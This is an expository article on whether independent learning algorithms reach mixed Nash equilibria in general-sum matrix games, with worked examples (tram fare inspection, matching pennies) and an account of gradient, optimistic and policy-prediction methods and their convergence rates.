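# Do independent learners reach mixed Nash equilibria in general-sum matrix games?

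## Mixed equilibria, independent learners and the meanings of convergence

In a matrix game, every player simultaneously picks one of finitely many actions, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Rock-paper-scissors is a matrix game, and so is a simplified price contest in which two shops each post a price before seeing the other's. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and common-interest if all players receive the same payoff. "General-sum" covers all matrix games, however the players' payoffs are related.

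Players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The players draw from their distributions independently, and each cares about its expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, a profile $x^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$u_i(x_i^*; x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i; x_{-i}^*)$$

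for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $x_i$, where $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff and $x_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's strategies. John Nash proved around 1950 that every matrix game has at least one such profile, as long as random strategies count. An equilibrium is pure if every player uses a single action, mixed if at least one player randomises, and fully mixed if every action of every player has positive probability. It is strict if each player has exactly one best reply, and a strict equilibrium is always pure.

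Nash's proof does not show how players would reach an equilibrium. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, use a classroom game to show why repetition might help. Each student writes down a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everybody to write 0, yet real students' numbers typically average about 30. If the class repeats the game and sees the results, the numbers drift down towards 0 without anyone needing to reason about equilibrium. But 0 is a pure equilibrium, and each student has a reason to move towards it, whereas players have no such reason to move towards a mixed equilibrium.

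### Why a player has no reason to mix correctly

This example is a game between a tram passenger and a ticket inspector, with invented numbers. The fare is 2 and the fine is 10. The effort of checking lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a fare dodger brings a bonus of 4. Each cell gives the passenger's payoff, then the inspector's.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
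| Passenger dodges | −10, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Passenger pays | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |

This game has no pure equilibrium. If the passenger always pays, the inspector stops inspecting. The passenger then dodges the fare, so the inspector starts inspecting again and the passenger goes back to paying.

Let $x$ be the probability that the passenger dodges and $y$ the probability that the inspector checks. The passenger's expected payoff is $-2 + x(2 - 10y)$ and the inspector's is $y(4x - 1)$. The passenger does best to always dodge if $y$ is below 1/5 and to never dodge if $y$ is above 1/5. The passenger's payoff doesn't depend on $x$ when $y = 1/5$, so the passenger will randomise only at that value. By the same reasoning, the inspector will randomise only if $x = 1/4$. In the unique equilibrium, therefore, the passenger dodges a quarter of the time and the inspector checks a fifth of the time.

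The passenger's equilibrium probability of dodging, one quarter, depends on the inspector's bonus and effort, not on the fine. Doubling the fine to 20 leaves that probability unchanged but lowers the inspector's probability of checking from a fifth to a tenth. At equilibrium the passenger earns −2 whether he always dodges, never dodges or mixes the two, so his own payoffs give him no reason to dodge exactly a quarter of the time. But if he dodges with probability 0.3, checking becomes strictly profitable and the inspector has a reason to check every tram, so play starts to move away from the equilibrium.

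The same holds in every matrix game. At equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn that player the same payoff, and no unused action earns more (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020, *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*). Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, describe a three-player game in which each player must therefore choose the probabilities that keep another player indifferent, so the right strategy "is dictated by a payoff that she does not know".

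### What an independent learner may observe

An independent learner is an agent that updates its strategy from its own experience, without computing a joint solution with the other agents. "Experience" can mean very different things, and results for one kind of learner often don't hold for another.

A learner with the least information sees only its own reward. A passenger who paid the fare learns that he is 2 poorer, but not whether dodging would have worked. Ozdaglar and colleagues call this the minimal-information setting and note that such a player may not even know that an opponent exists. A better-informed learner sees after each round what every one of its actions would have earned. A learner that sees the others' actions and knows its own payoff table can calculate those rewards, and can also estimate the others' probabilities from their past frequencies. The most informed learner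 observes the others' mixed strategies, meaning the exact probabilities behind their choices. Theoretical work often assumes this, but it is rare in practice.

All of these learners can satisfy a restriction that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell made central to the subject. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule *uncoupled* if it does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. In continuous time this means

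$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x; u_i),$$

where $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which player $i$'s strategy changes. The rule $F_i$ may use the whole current profile $x$, but of the payoff functions only the player's own. There is a simple test. If a player has the same payoff function in two games, then at any given profile an uncoupled rule must move that player's strategy in the same way in both. A rule such as "compute the equilibrium and walk towards it" fails the test, since the equilibrium depends on everybody's payoffs. In the tram example, an uncoupled passenger must respond identically whether the inspector's bonus is 4 or 8, although the equilibrium rate of dodging is 1/4 in one case and 1/8 in the other.

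The meaning of "uncoupled" has changed somewhat since 2003. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, also forbid any dependence on the others' learning rules, while *The Harder Path* (2026), a paper on zero-sum games, uses the word for two algorithms that run without communicating. Only the payoff-based sense from 2003 matters below. A learner that sees only its own reward automatically meets that definition, but an uncoupled learner may know far more than its own reward.

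Hart and Mas-Colell distinguish being in equilibrium from reaching one. If rational players each know their own payoffs and the strategies everyone is using, they must already be in equilibrium, because each is best-replying to the others. An uncoupled rule can use the same knowledge, but Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game.

### Four meanings of convergence

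*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review article (Hartline, 2026), gives an example that can distinguish four claims that are all called convergence. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for ties. A win pays 1, a loss pays −1, and a tie pays each player −6. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3.

Now suppose the players take turns best-replying to each other, starting with rock for the row player and scissors for the column player. The column player answers rock with paper, the row player answers paper with scissors, and so on. Play cycles through all six untied pairs of actions forever.

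The most demanding claim is that the *strategies in use*, the probabilities with which the players act, approach an equilibrium. This is called last-iterate or day-to-day convergence. It fails here because in every round each player puts probability one on a single action, and that action keeps changing.

The *time average* of the strategies does approach the equilibrium. Each player uses rock, paper and scissors equally often over a full cycle, so the average strategies approach 1/3 each. A good part of the classical literature means this kind of convergence when it reports success. In fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the opponent's past action frequencies, Ozdaglar and colleagues define convergence as convergence of the players' *beliefs*, which are averages of past play. *The Harder Path* separates last-iterate convergence from "output convergence", which only requires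 that an algorithm can produce a good sequence of strategies on request, whatever it played while learning.

*Average payoffs* also converge, but not to the equilibrium payoff. At equilibrium, the players mix independently and tie in a third of all rounds, so each averages −2. The cycling players never tie, and each averages 0. Someone who looked only at each player's action frequencies would conclude that the players had reached the equilibrium, and would underestimate each player's average payoff by 2 per round.

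The difference lies in the *joint play*, the frequency of each pair of actions. It settles on the six untied pairs, each with probability 1/6. Two players who randomise independently could not produce that distribution, so it is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is a correlated equilibrium.

To see what that means, imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player, on hearing its instruction, does best to follow it. Suppose that the mediator draws from the six untied pairs and the row player hears "paper". The column player must then hold rock or scissors, with equal chances. Paper earns 0 on average, whereas a switch to rock would earn −2.5 and a switch to scissors −3.5, so the row player follows. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure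 Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, write the condition for a distribution $\psi$ over action profiles $s$ as

$$\sum_{s:\, s_i = j} \psi(s)\,[u_i(k, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)] \le 0$$

for every player $i$, every instruction $j$ and every alternative $k$.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. The player must decide *before* hearing the instruction whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action, so the sum runs over all profiles. In Hartline's game, suppose the mediator tosses a coin to choose between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors). Following earns 0 on average. Committing to rock also earns 0, and the other two commitments earn −3.5 and −2.5, so neither player gains by committing to a fixed action. But a player who hears "paper" knows that the opponent holds scissors and would rather play rock, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not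 a correlated equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The coarse notion is very weak. Flokas and colleagues cite a result that such an equilibrium can put all its probability on strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

### Regret

Joint play matters so much in this field because of its tie to regret, which is how much more the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned. After $n$ rounds a player's average regret is

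$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_a^t - \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_{a^t}^t\right],$$

where $u_a^t$ is what action $a$ would have paid in round $t$ and $a^t$ is the action that the player took. A no-regret learner's average regret goes to zero (or below) whatever the others do. Swap regret is a stricter yardstick. It compares the player's record with what would have happened had the player replaced each action, every time it came up, with some other action of its choice.

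According to Hartline, the frequencies of joint play approach the coarse correlated equilibria if all players have vanishing regret, and the correlated equilibria if all have vanishing swap regret. The cycling players meet both conditions, even though their strategies never settle. They earned 0 a round, while any fixed action would have earned them −2, so their regret is negative.

With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, a standard method that observes the payoff of every action guarantees expected average regret of at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ over $n$ rounds. For a learner that observes only its own reward, the corresponding bound in Hartline's review is $2.63h\sqrt{k \ln k / n}$, which is about four times as large with ten actions. This learner also has to keep trying actions that look bad, because it has no other way to find out their payoffs. Hartline's construction therefore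 gives every action a minimum probability, and a learner with such a minimum cannot exactly play an equilibrium that gives any action a smaller probability.

The word "approach" also needs care, because Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem of 2000 concerns convergence to the *set* of correlated equilibria. Joint frequencies of play get close to the set and stay close, but they may keep moving around inside it forever. Hart and Mas-Colell also doubted that simple procedures could be guaranteed to reach the smaller set of Nash equilibria, partly because all the players observe the same history, which acts as a shared signal and tends to correlate their actions.

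Two-player zero-sum games are the exception. Let $v$ be the row player's average payoff. If the row player has no regret, no fixed action earns more than $v$ against the column player's average strategy. If the column player has no regret either, no fixed column action holds the row player's average strategy to a payoff below $v$. The two average strategies are then best replies to each other, so no-regret learning reaches a Nash equilibrium *on average*. Hartline writes that the three equilibrium notions coincide in these games. That is true of each player's own frequencies and payoffs, though the joint distribution can still be correlated. The argument fails with general-sum payoffs because the two inequalities no longer involve the same $v$.

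### Stability and the game Jacobian

Researchers studying the strategies in use usually ask first what happens after a small disturbance. Flokas and colleagues call an equilibrium *stable* if learners that start close enough to it remain near it, and *attracting* if learners that start close enough eventually reach it. An equilibrium with both properties is *asymptotically stable*. If learners stay near an equilibrium without approaching it, as a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging about its lowest point, the equilibrium is *neutrally stable*. Flokas and colleagues proved that under a large family of no-regret rules, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable, so no mixed equilibrium can be.

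The tool for such questions is the game Jacobian, the matrix saying how each player's payoff gradient changes with every player's strategy. In the tram game, the passenger's gradient (the extra payoff per unit of extra dodging) is $2 - 10y$, and the inspector's is $4x - 1$. Differentiating each with respect to $x$ and $y$ gives

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -10 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are zero because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so changing its own strategy does not change its own gradient. This is the earlier indifference calculation written in matrix form.

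Suppose that both players continuously adjust their probabilities in proportion to their gradients. A small disturbance then splits into components, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda = a + ib$ of the Jacobian, and each component evolves like

$$e^{\lambda t} = e^{at}(\cos bt + i \sin bt).$$

The imaginary part $b$ only makes the disturbance rotate. The disturbance dies out if the real part $a$ is negative and grows if $a$ is positive. In the tram game $\lambda^2 = -40$, so the eigenvalues are about $\pm 6.3i$, with real part zero. The passenger's and inspector's strategies therefore circle the equilibrium without spiralling in or out.

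Two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver chooses each side with probability one half. The Jacobian there has off-diagonal entries of 2 and eigenvalues of 2 and −2. If one driver becomes more likely to choose left and the other more likely to choose right by the same amount, the disturbance dies out. Any shared shift toward one side grows, however small it is, until both drive on that side.

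No fully mixed equilibrium can do better than the tram game on this test. The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is zero for a game Jacobian, so if one eigenvalue has a negative real part, another must have a positive real part. So and Ma show that the same holds when players move in any of a broad range of payoff-improving directions instead of following their gradients exactly. They conclude that stability is possible only if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

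When the real parts are exactly zero, the linear approximation cannot show whether the learners slowly approach the equilibrium or slowly move away from it, and the smaller terms it omits may determine which happens. The sign test also applies only in continuous time. A learner that moves in separate steps of size $\eta$ multiplies each component of the disturbance by $1 + \eta\lambda$ at every step, so the disturbance shrinks only if that number is less than one in absolute value. Rules with memory or deliberate smoothing have different Jacobians, with additional terms, so they may converge where plain gradient-following cannot.

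### The question in exact form

Suppose each player of a general-sum matrix game runs an uncoupled learning rule using a specified kind of information, and the game has a mixed Nash equilibrium. The question is whether the players' current strategies approach that equilibrium and, if so, from which starting points, how closely and how fast. Closeness matters because many methods are designed to reach only an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. It also matters whether a rule must work in one game, a class of games or all games.

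Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature arises because researchers answer different versions of this question. Fictitious play converges in zero-sum games in the sense that the players' beliefs converge. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 procedure works in every matrix game, but there the joint frequencies of play converge, and they converge to the set of correlated equilibria. Their 2003 impossibility theorem is about whether the strategies in use can reach the exact Nash equilibrium in every game of a family. Alongside the theorem, they mention uncoupled rules that stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving its neighbourhood indefinitely. Whether such rules count as learning the equilibrium depends on what the equilibrium is needed for.

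Where the time average converges, it is good enough for computing an equilibrium, since one can report the average and ignore the path. It is much less useful for predicting what a rival will do next. For example, Hartline reports that frequent bidders' bids in online advertising auctions cycle and do not look like an equilibrium of the single auction. Economists who want to infer what an advertisement is worth to a bidder have therefore begun to assume low regret instead of equilibrium.

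## Matching pennies and gradient ascent

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. If $x$ is the row player's probability of heads and $y$ the column player's, the row player's expected payoff is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ and the column player's is the negative of that.

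A gradient-ascent learner works out whether a slightly higher probability of heads would raise its expected payoff, and moves in the better direction by an amount proportional to the slope. With step size $\eta$,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_r}{\partial x}(x_k, y_k), \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_c}{\partial y}(x_k, y_k),$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected payoffs of the row and column players. If a step would carry a probability below 0 or above 1, the player stops at the boundary. The row player needs its own payoff table and the column player's current probabilities, but not the column player's payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled.

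### Two-by-two games as linear systems

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out what gradient ascent does in every game with two players and two actions each. Let $r_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ be the row and column players' payoffs when the row player takes action $i$ and the column player action $j$, and let

$$u = r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21}, \qquad u' = c_{11} + c_{22} - c_{12} - c_{21}.$$

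The number $u$ measures how much the row player's advantage from action 1 over action 2 grows when the column player switches from action 2 to action 1. The number $u'$ does the same for the column player. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial V_r}{\partial x} = uy - (r_{22} - r_{12}), \qquad \frac{\partial V_c}{\partial y} = u'x - (c_{22} - c_{21}).$$

Singh and colleagues first let the step size shrink to zero, which turns the gradients into velocities. They call this version infinitesimal gradient ascent, or IGA. Inside the unit square of possible strategy pairs it is a linear system,

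$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot x \\ \dot y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & u \\ u' & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} r_{22} - r_{12} \\ c_{22} - c_{21} \end{pmatrix},$$

whose matrix is the game Jacobian. If neither $u$ nor $u'$ is zero, both velocities vanish at a single point, the centre, with $x^* = (c_{22} - c_{21})/u'$ and $y^* = (r_{22} - r_{12})/u$. The centre is a Nash equilibrium if it lies in the unit square. The eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2 = uu'$, so the sign of $uu'$ decides how the players move.

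If $uu'$ is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. This is the case for the two drivers in the previous section, where $u = u' = 2$. Unless they start on the line $x + y = 1$, they end up at a corner of the square, where both use a pure strategy.

If $uu'$ is zero, at least one player's gradient does not depend on what the opponent does. In a prisoner's dilemma where betrayal always shortens a prisoner's own sentence by one year, both $u$ and $u'$ are zero, and each prisoner's probability of staying silent falls at a constant rate until it reaches 0. If only one number is zero, the strategy of the player whose number is zero settles first. The other player's gradient is constant from then on, so that player's strategy settles too.

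If $uu'$ is negative, one player gains from matching and the other from differing. The eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the paths around the centre are ellipses on which $|u'|p^2 + |u|q^2$ is constant, where $p = x - x^*$ and $q = y - y^*$. If the centre lies on the boundary of the square or outside it, the players reach an edge and settle at an equilibrium there. If it lies inside, they circle forever unless they start at the centre. In that case, a path that hits an edge slides along it and eventually joins the largest ellipse that fits in the square. In the tram game, with $u = -10$ and $u' = 4$, the passenger's probability of dodging on that ellipse varies between 0 and 1/2, and the inspector's probability of checking varies between about 0.04 and 0.36.

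Singh and colleagues proved that when both players of a two-by-two game follow IGA, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to the payoffs of one. Only the circling paths need a separate argument. On an ellipse, $p$ follows a cosine and $q$ the corresponding sine. The row player's payoff is

$$V_r = V_r^* + kq + upq$$

for some constant $k$. There is no term in $p$ alone, because the row player's gradient is zero at the centre. Over a full lap $q$ averages to zero, and so does $pq$, since the product of a sine and a cosine is half the sine of twice the angle. Only the equilibrium payoff $V_r^*$ remains.

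The theorem applies only to gradient ascent with two actions per player. In Hartline's three-action game, players who took turns best-replying earned 0 on average, while the equilibrium payoff was −2. Even in matching pennies, where average payoffs match the equilibrium, each player's expected payoff swings between −1/2 and 1/2 on the largest orbit, and four times per cycle one of the players chooses a side with certainty.

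### Finite steps

Matching pennies has $u = 4$ and $u' = -4$, so its eigenvalues are $\pm 4i$. With $p$ and $q$ measured from the equilibrium, the strategies obey $\dot p = 4q$ and $\dot q = -4p$. In continuous time they circle the equilibrium at a fixed radius, once every $2\pi/4 \approx 1.57$ units of time.

Real learners take separate steps. A step of size $\eta$ moves the players from $(p, q)$ to $(p + 4\eta q,\; q - 4\eta p)$. In the new squared distance from the equilibrium the cross terms cancel, which leaves

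$$p_{k+1}^2 + q_{k+1}^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(p_k^2 + q_k^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1 + 16\eta^2}$, because the players move along the tangent to the circle and end up outside it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the distance grows by 0.08% per step, which compounds to about 13% per lap. Players who start 0.1 from the equilibrium reach the edge of the square after roughly 2,000 steps, and with $\eta = 0.001$ they take about 200,000. Once they reach the edge, the boundary keeps them close to the largest circle that fits in the square.

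Decreasing the step size over time bounds the growth, but the players keep circling. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, $\eta_k = k^{-2/3}$. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, so the product of the growth factors is finite. The circling never stops because the steps themselves have an infinite sum. Their theorem for decreasing steps therefore gives the same guarantee as for IGA.

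The outward drift seen with plain gradients also occurs with follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of no-regret rules. A player using such a rule picks the strategy that would have done best so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme strategies. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) reports that these players move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, and in a class of multiplayer games that includes them.

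### Responding to extrapolated payoffs

The players circle because each responds to the opponent's current strategy, which has changed by the time the response takes effect. One possible fix is for each player to respond to the payoffs as they will be a short time $\gamma$ later.

Let $z$ be the vector of deviations from equilibrium, so that the players' gradients are $Jz$. Extrapolated by $\gamma$, the gradients become $Jz + \gamma J\dot z$. Players who follow the extrapolated gradients move according to

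$$\dot z = J(z + \gamma \dot z), \qquad\text{or}\qquad (I - \gamma J)\,\dot z = Jz.$$

Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ this reduces to

$$\dot z = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \gamma\lambda}\, z.$$

Prediction thus replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $\lambda/(1 - \gamma\lambda)$. For a purely imaginary eigenvalue $i\omega$, the new value is

$$\frac{i\omega}{1 - i\gamma\omega} = \frac{-\gamma\omega^2 + i\omega}{1 + \gamma^2\omega^2}.$$

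The eigenvalues now have a negative real part, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. In matching pennies with $\gamma = 0.1$, they change from $\pm 4i$ to about $-1.4 \pm 3.4i$, and each lap ends about 8% as far from the equilibrium as it began. Convergence is fastest at $\gamma = 1/\omega$, here 0.25, and slows if the players look further ahead.

For a general eigenvalue $\lambda = a + ib$, the new real part has the sign of $a - \gamma(a^2 + b^2)$. Prediction can therefore stabilise some equilibria that plain gradient learners spiral away from, if $\gamma$ exceeds $a/(a^2 + b^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the eigenvalue $1 + 3i$ becomes $-1 + 3i$. But $\gamma$ must also stay below $1/a$, because a player can measure how fast its gradient is changing only with some delay, and above that limit its reactions to its own forecasts build up instead of dying out.

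If the eigenvalue is real and positive, $b$ is zero and the two limits coincide, so no value of $\gamma$ works. For the two drivers, forecasting with $\gamma = 0.1$ raises the positive eigenvalue from 2 to 2.5, so they leave their mixed equilibrium sooner.

### Own past gradients or the opponent's gradient

To forecast its payoffs, a player has to find out how they are changing. Optimistic gradient methods use the player's own last two gradients. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$, the update is

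$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,[\,g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1})\,] = x_k + \eta\,(2g_k - g_{k-1}),$$

which extrapolates one step ahead, so that $\gamma = \eta$. To see the effect, suppose that each step multiplies a deviation by a number $m$. The update then requires

$$m^2 = (1 + 2\eta\lambda)\,m - \eta\lambda.$$

In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$, $\eta\lambda = 0.4i$, and the solutions are $0.8 + 0.4i$ and $0.2 + 0.4i$. Their absolute values are 0.89 and 0.45, so the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 11% per step. Plain gradient ascent with the same step size increases it by 8% per step. The optimistic learners also diverge if $\eta$ is above $1/(4\sqrt 3) \approx 0.14$.

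The extragradient method reaches a similar result with two gradient evaluations per step. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, return to where they started and use the new gradients for the real step.

Optimistic and extragradient methods both approximate an implicit step, $z_{k+1} = z_k + \eta J z_{k+1}$, in which players respond to the strategies they are about to adopt. That step multiplies a deviation by $1/(1 - \eta\lambda) = 1 + \eta\lambda/(1 - \eta\lambda)$, which is the prediction formula with $\gamma = \eta$. Independent learners cannot take an implicit step because it requires knowing the opponent's next strategy. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that implicit steps always bring the players closer to equilibrium in the games they study. They then prove that optimistic and extragradient methods stay close enough to the implicit step to do the same.

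Policy-prediction methods instead forecast the opponent's strategy directly. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, introduced IGA-PP, in which the row player moves according to

$$\dot x = \frac{\partial V_r}{\partial x}\!\left(x,\; y + \gamma\,\frac{\partial V_c}{\partial y}(x, y)\right),$$

and the column player does the same with the roles exchanged. The row player now needs the column player's gradient, which depends on the column player's payoffs, so the rule is no longer uncoupled. In the tram game, a passenger who uses IGA-PP moves differently if the inspector's bonus is 8 instead of 4, even when both players' current probabilities are the same. An optimistic passenger never needs to know the bonus, because the inspector's movements show up as changes in his own gradient.

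The Jacobian for two IGA-PP players is $J + \gamma J^2$. Its eigenvalues, $\lambda + \gamma\lambda^2$, are the first two terms of the expansion of $\lambda/(1 - \gamma\lambda)$. In a two-by-two game they equal $\gamma uu' \pm \sqrt{uu'}$, or $-1.6 \pm 4i$ in matching pennies with $\gamma = 0.1$. Zhang and Lesser proved that for small enough $\gamma$ and infinitesimal steps, two IGA-PP players converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-by-two game. Play also converges if only one player predicts and the other uses plain gradient ascent, though in matching pennies the pull towards equilibrium is then half as strong. Zhang and Lesser also designed a practical version, PGA-APP, for players who see only their own rewards. In their simulations it also converged in cases the theorem does not cover, but they proved only that it learns an optimal policy against opponents with fixed strategies.

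### The games in which GA-SPP converges

Song, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*, extended policy prediction to finite steps and more actions. In their method, gradient ascent with shrinking policy prediction (GA-SPP), each player forecasts the opponent's strategy by moving the opponent's current strategy a distance $\gamma$ along the opponent's gradient. If the forecast is not a valid probability distribution, the player replaces it with the nearest valid strategy. The player then takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ against the forecast. If neither player's strategy changes but the forecasts differ from the current strategies, the players shorten $\gamma$ and try again. This keeps them from stopping at a point that only looks like an equilibrium because of a poor forecast.

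A simulation of a two-by-three game shows why forecasts should be valid strategies. In the game's equilibrium, the row player uses its first action a third of the time, and the column player splits its play equally between two actions and never uses the third. IGA-PP settled at a point that was not an equilibrium, while GA-SPP reached the equilibrium at both prediction lengths tested. An IGA-PP forecast can give the column player's unused action a negative probability, so the row player responds to an invalid strategy.

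Song and colleagues proved that GA-SPP converges to a Nash equilibrium in three classes of two-player games:

- "positive semi-definite" games with any number of actions, which include all zero-sum games
- games with two actions for one player and $n$ for the other, if multiplying one player's payoffs by some positive constant cancels the interaction between the players' strategies in their total payoff
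- all two-by-two games

These classes are narrower than they look. A game is positive semi-definite if the players' total payoff $S = V_r + V_c$ satisfies

$$S(x_1, y_1) + S(x_2, y_2) \ge S(x_1, y_2) + S(x_2, y_1)$$

for all strategies $x_1, x_2$ of the row player and $y_1, y_2$ of the column player. But swapping the labels of $y_1$ and $y_2$ reverses the inequality, so the two sides must always be equal. That is possible only if $S$ is the sum of a term that depends on $x$ alone and a term that depends on $y$ alone. The $y$ term can be subtracted from the row player's payoff and the $x$ term from the column player's without changing anybody's incentives, since no player controls the opponent's strategy. What remains is a zero-sum game with the same gradients.

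The two-by-$n$ class adds only a change of scale. It also includes two-by-two games with circling learners, because a positive multiple of $u'$ can always cancel $u$ when their signs differ. In the tram game, multiplying the inspector's payoffs by 2.5 is enough. The remaining two-by-two games have either a centre that almost all learners leave or at least one player whose preferred action never changes. For fully mixed equilibria that attract learners from all directions, the GA-SPP theorems therefore cover zero-sum games and games that are strategically equivalent to them.

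The published conditions on step sizes also need an addition. If $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the differences between each player's highest and lowest payoffs, $\eta$ and the initial $\gamma$ must both be below $1/(\delta_r + \delta_c)$, and $4\gamma^2\delta_r\delta_c$ must be below 1. In matching pennies this means that both must be below 1/4. But near the equilibrium, a GA-SPP step multiplies the squared distance by

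$$(1 - 16\gamma\eta)^2 + 16\eta^2,$$

which is about 1.58 if $\eta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. The players then move away although they meet every condition. If $\gamma = \eta$, any value below 1/4 works. Song and colleagues used forecasts much longer than their steps in their simulations, so they would not have run into the problem.

### Zero-sum rates when players see only their own rewards

All the methods above assume that a player can calculate its gradient. Researchers have recently studied how fast the strategies in use can converge in zero-sum games when players have less information. They usually measure progress by the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. In matching pennies the gap is $2|p| + 2|q|$.

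*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the convergence rates. With exact gradients, the gap can shrink in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. Optimistic methods can even converge geometrically, but the speed depends on the game and can be very low.

A player who sees only the reward of the action it took learns much more slowly. *The Harder Path* proves that if such players also do not observe each other's actions, no method can guarantee with high probability that the last-iterate gap shrinks faster than $t^{-1/4}$. The gap for time-averaged strategies can shrink at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategies and 100 million for the current ones.

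The proof uses a game in which the row player's expected losses are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 - \varepsilon & 1/3 + \varepsilon \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row player's equilibrium strategy depends on the sign of $\varepsilon$, which the row player does not know. The column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each action with probability 1/2, whatever the sign. When the column player does this, both of the row player's actions lose 1/2 on average for any $\varepsilon$, so the row player learns nothing about $\varepsilon$. If the column player is a distance $d$ from one half, $\varepsilon$ changes the row player's expected loss by only $2d\varepsilon$, and detecting an effect of that size takes on the order of $1/(d\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. Guaranteeing that the current gap is about $\varepsilon$ requires $d$ to be about $\varepsilon$ as well, so the row player needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$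 rounds. If only averages have to converge, the column player can keep moving far from one half, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. As in the indifference problem, a player learns less from its own rewards the closer its opponent is to a mixed equilibrium.

In February 2026, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues reached a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics...*. Their method also works when players choose from a continuous convex set instead of a list of actions. But a player observes the expected payoff of its whole mixed strategy, not the payoff of one randomly drawn action. In matching pennies, it would see a payoff such as 0.12 instead of a win or a loss.

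The method depends on that precision. In phase $n$, a player uses its current best estimate of the equilibrium for about half the rounds. For the rest, it mixes in an exploratory strategy with weight $1/n^2$. It recovers the exploratory strategy's payoff by comparing the two rewards and dividing by the weight, which would multiply ordinary sampling noise by $n^2$.

Two months later, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same rate for players who see only sampled rewards. Each player estimates an action's value by dividing the observed reward by the probability of the action taken, which can produce very large estimates for rare actions. The log-barrier, a penalty of $-\sum_a \log x_a$ on the action probabilities $x_a$, limits these estimates by keeping every probability away from zero.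 The penalty also shifts the point to which players converge, so in round $t$ they give it a weight roughly proportional to $t^{-1/4}$. The guarantee holds in every round, and players need not fix the number of rounds in advance.

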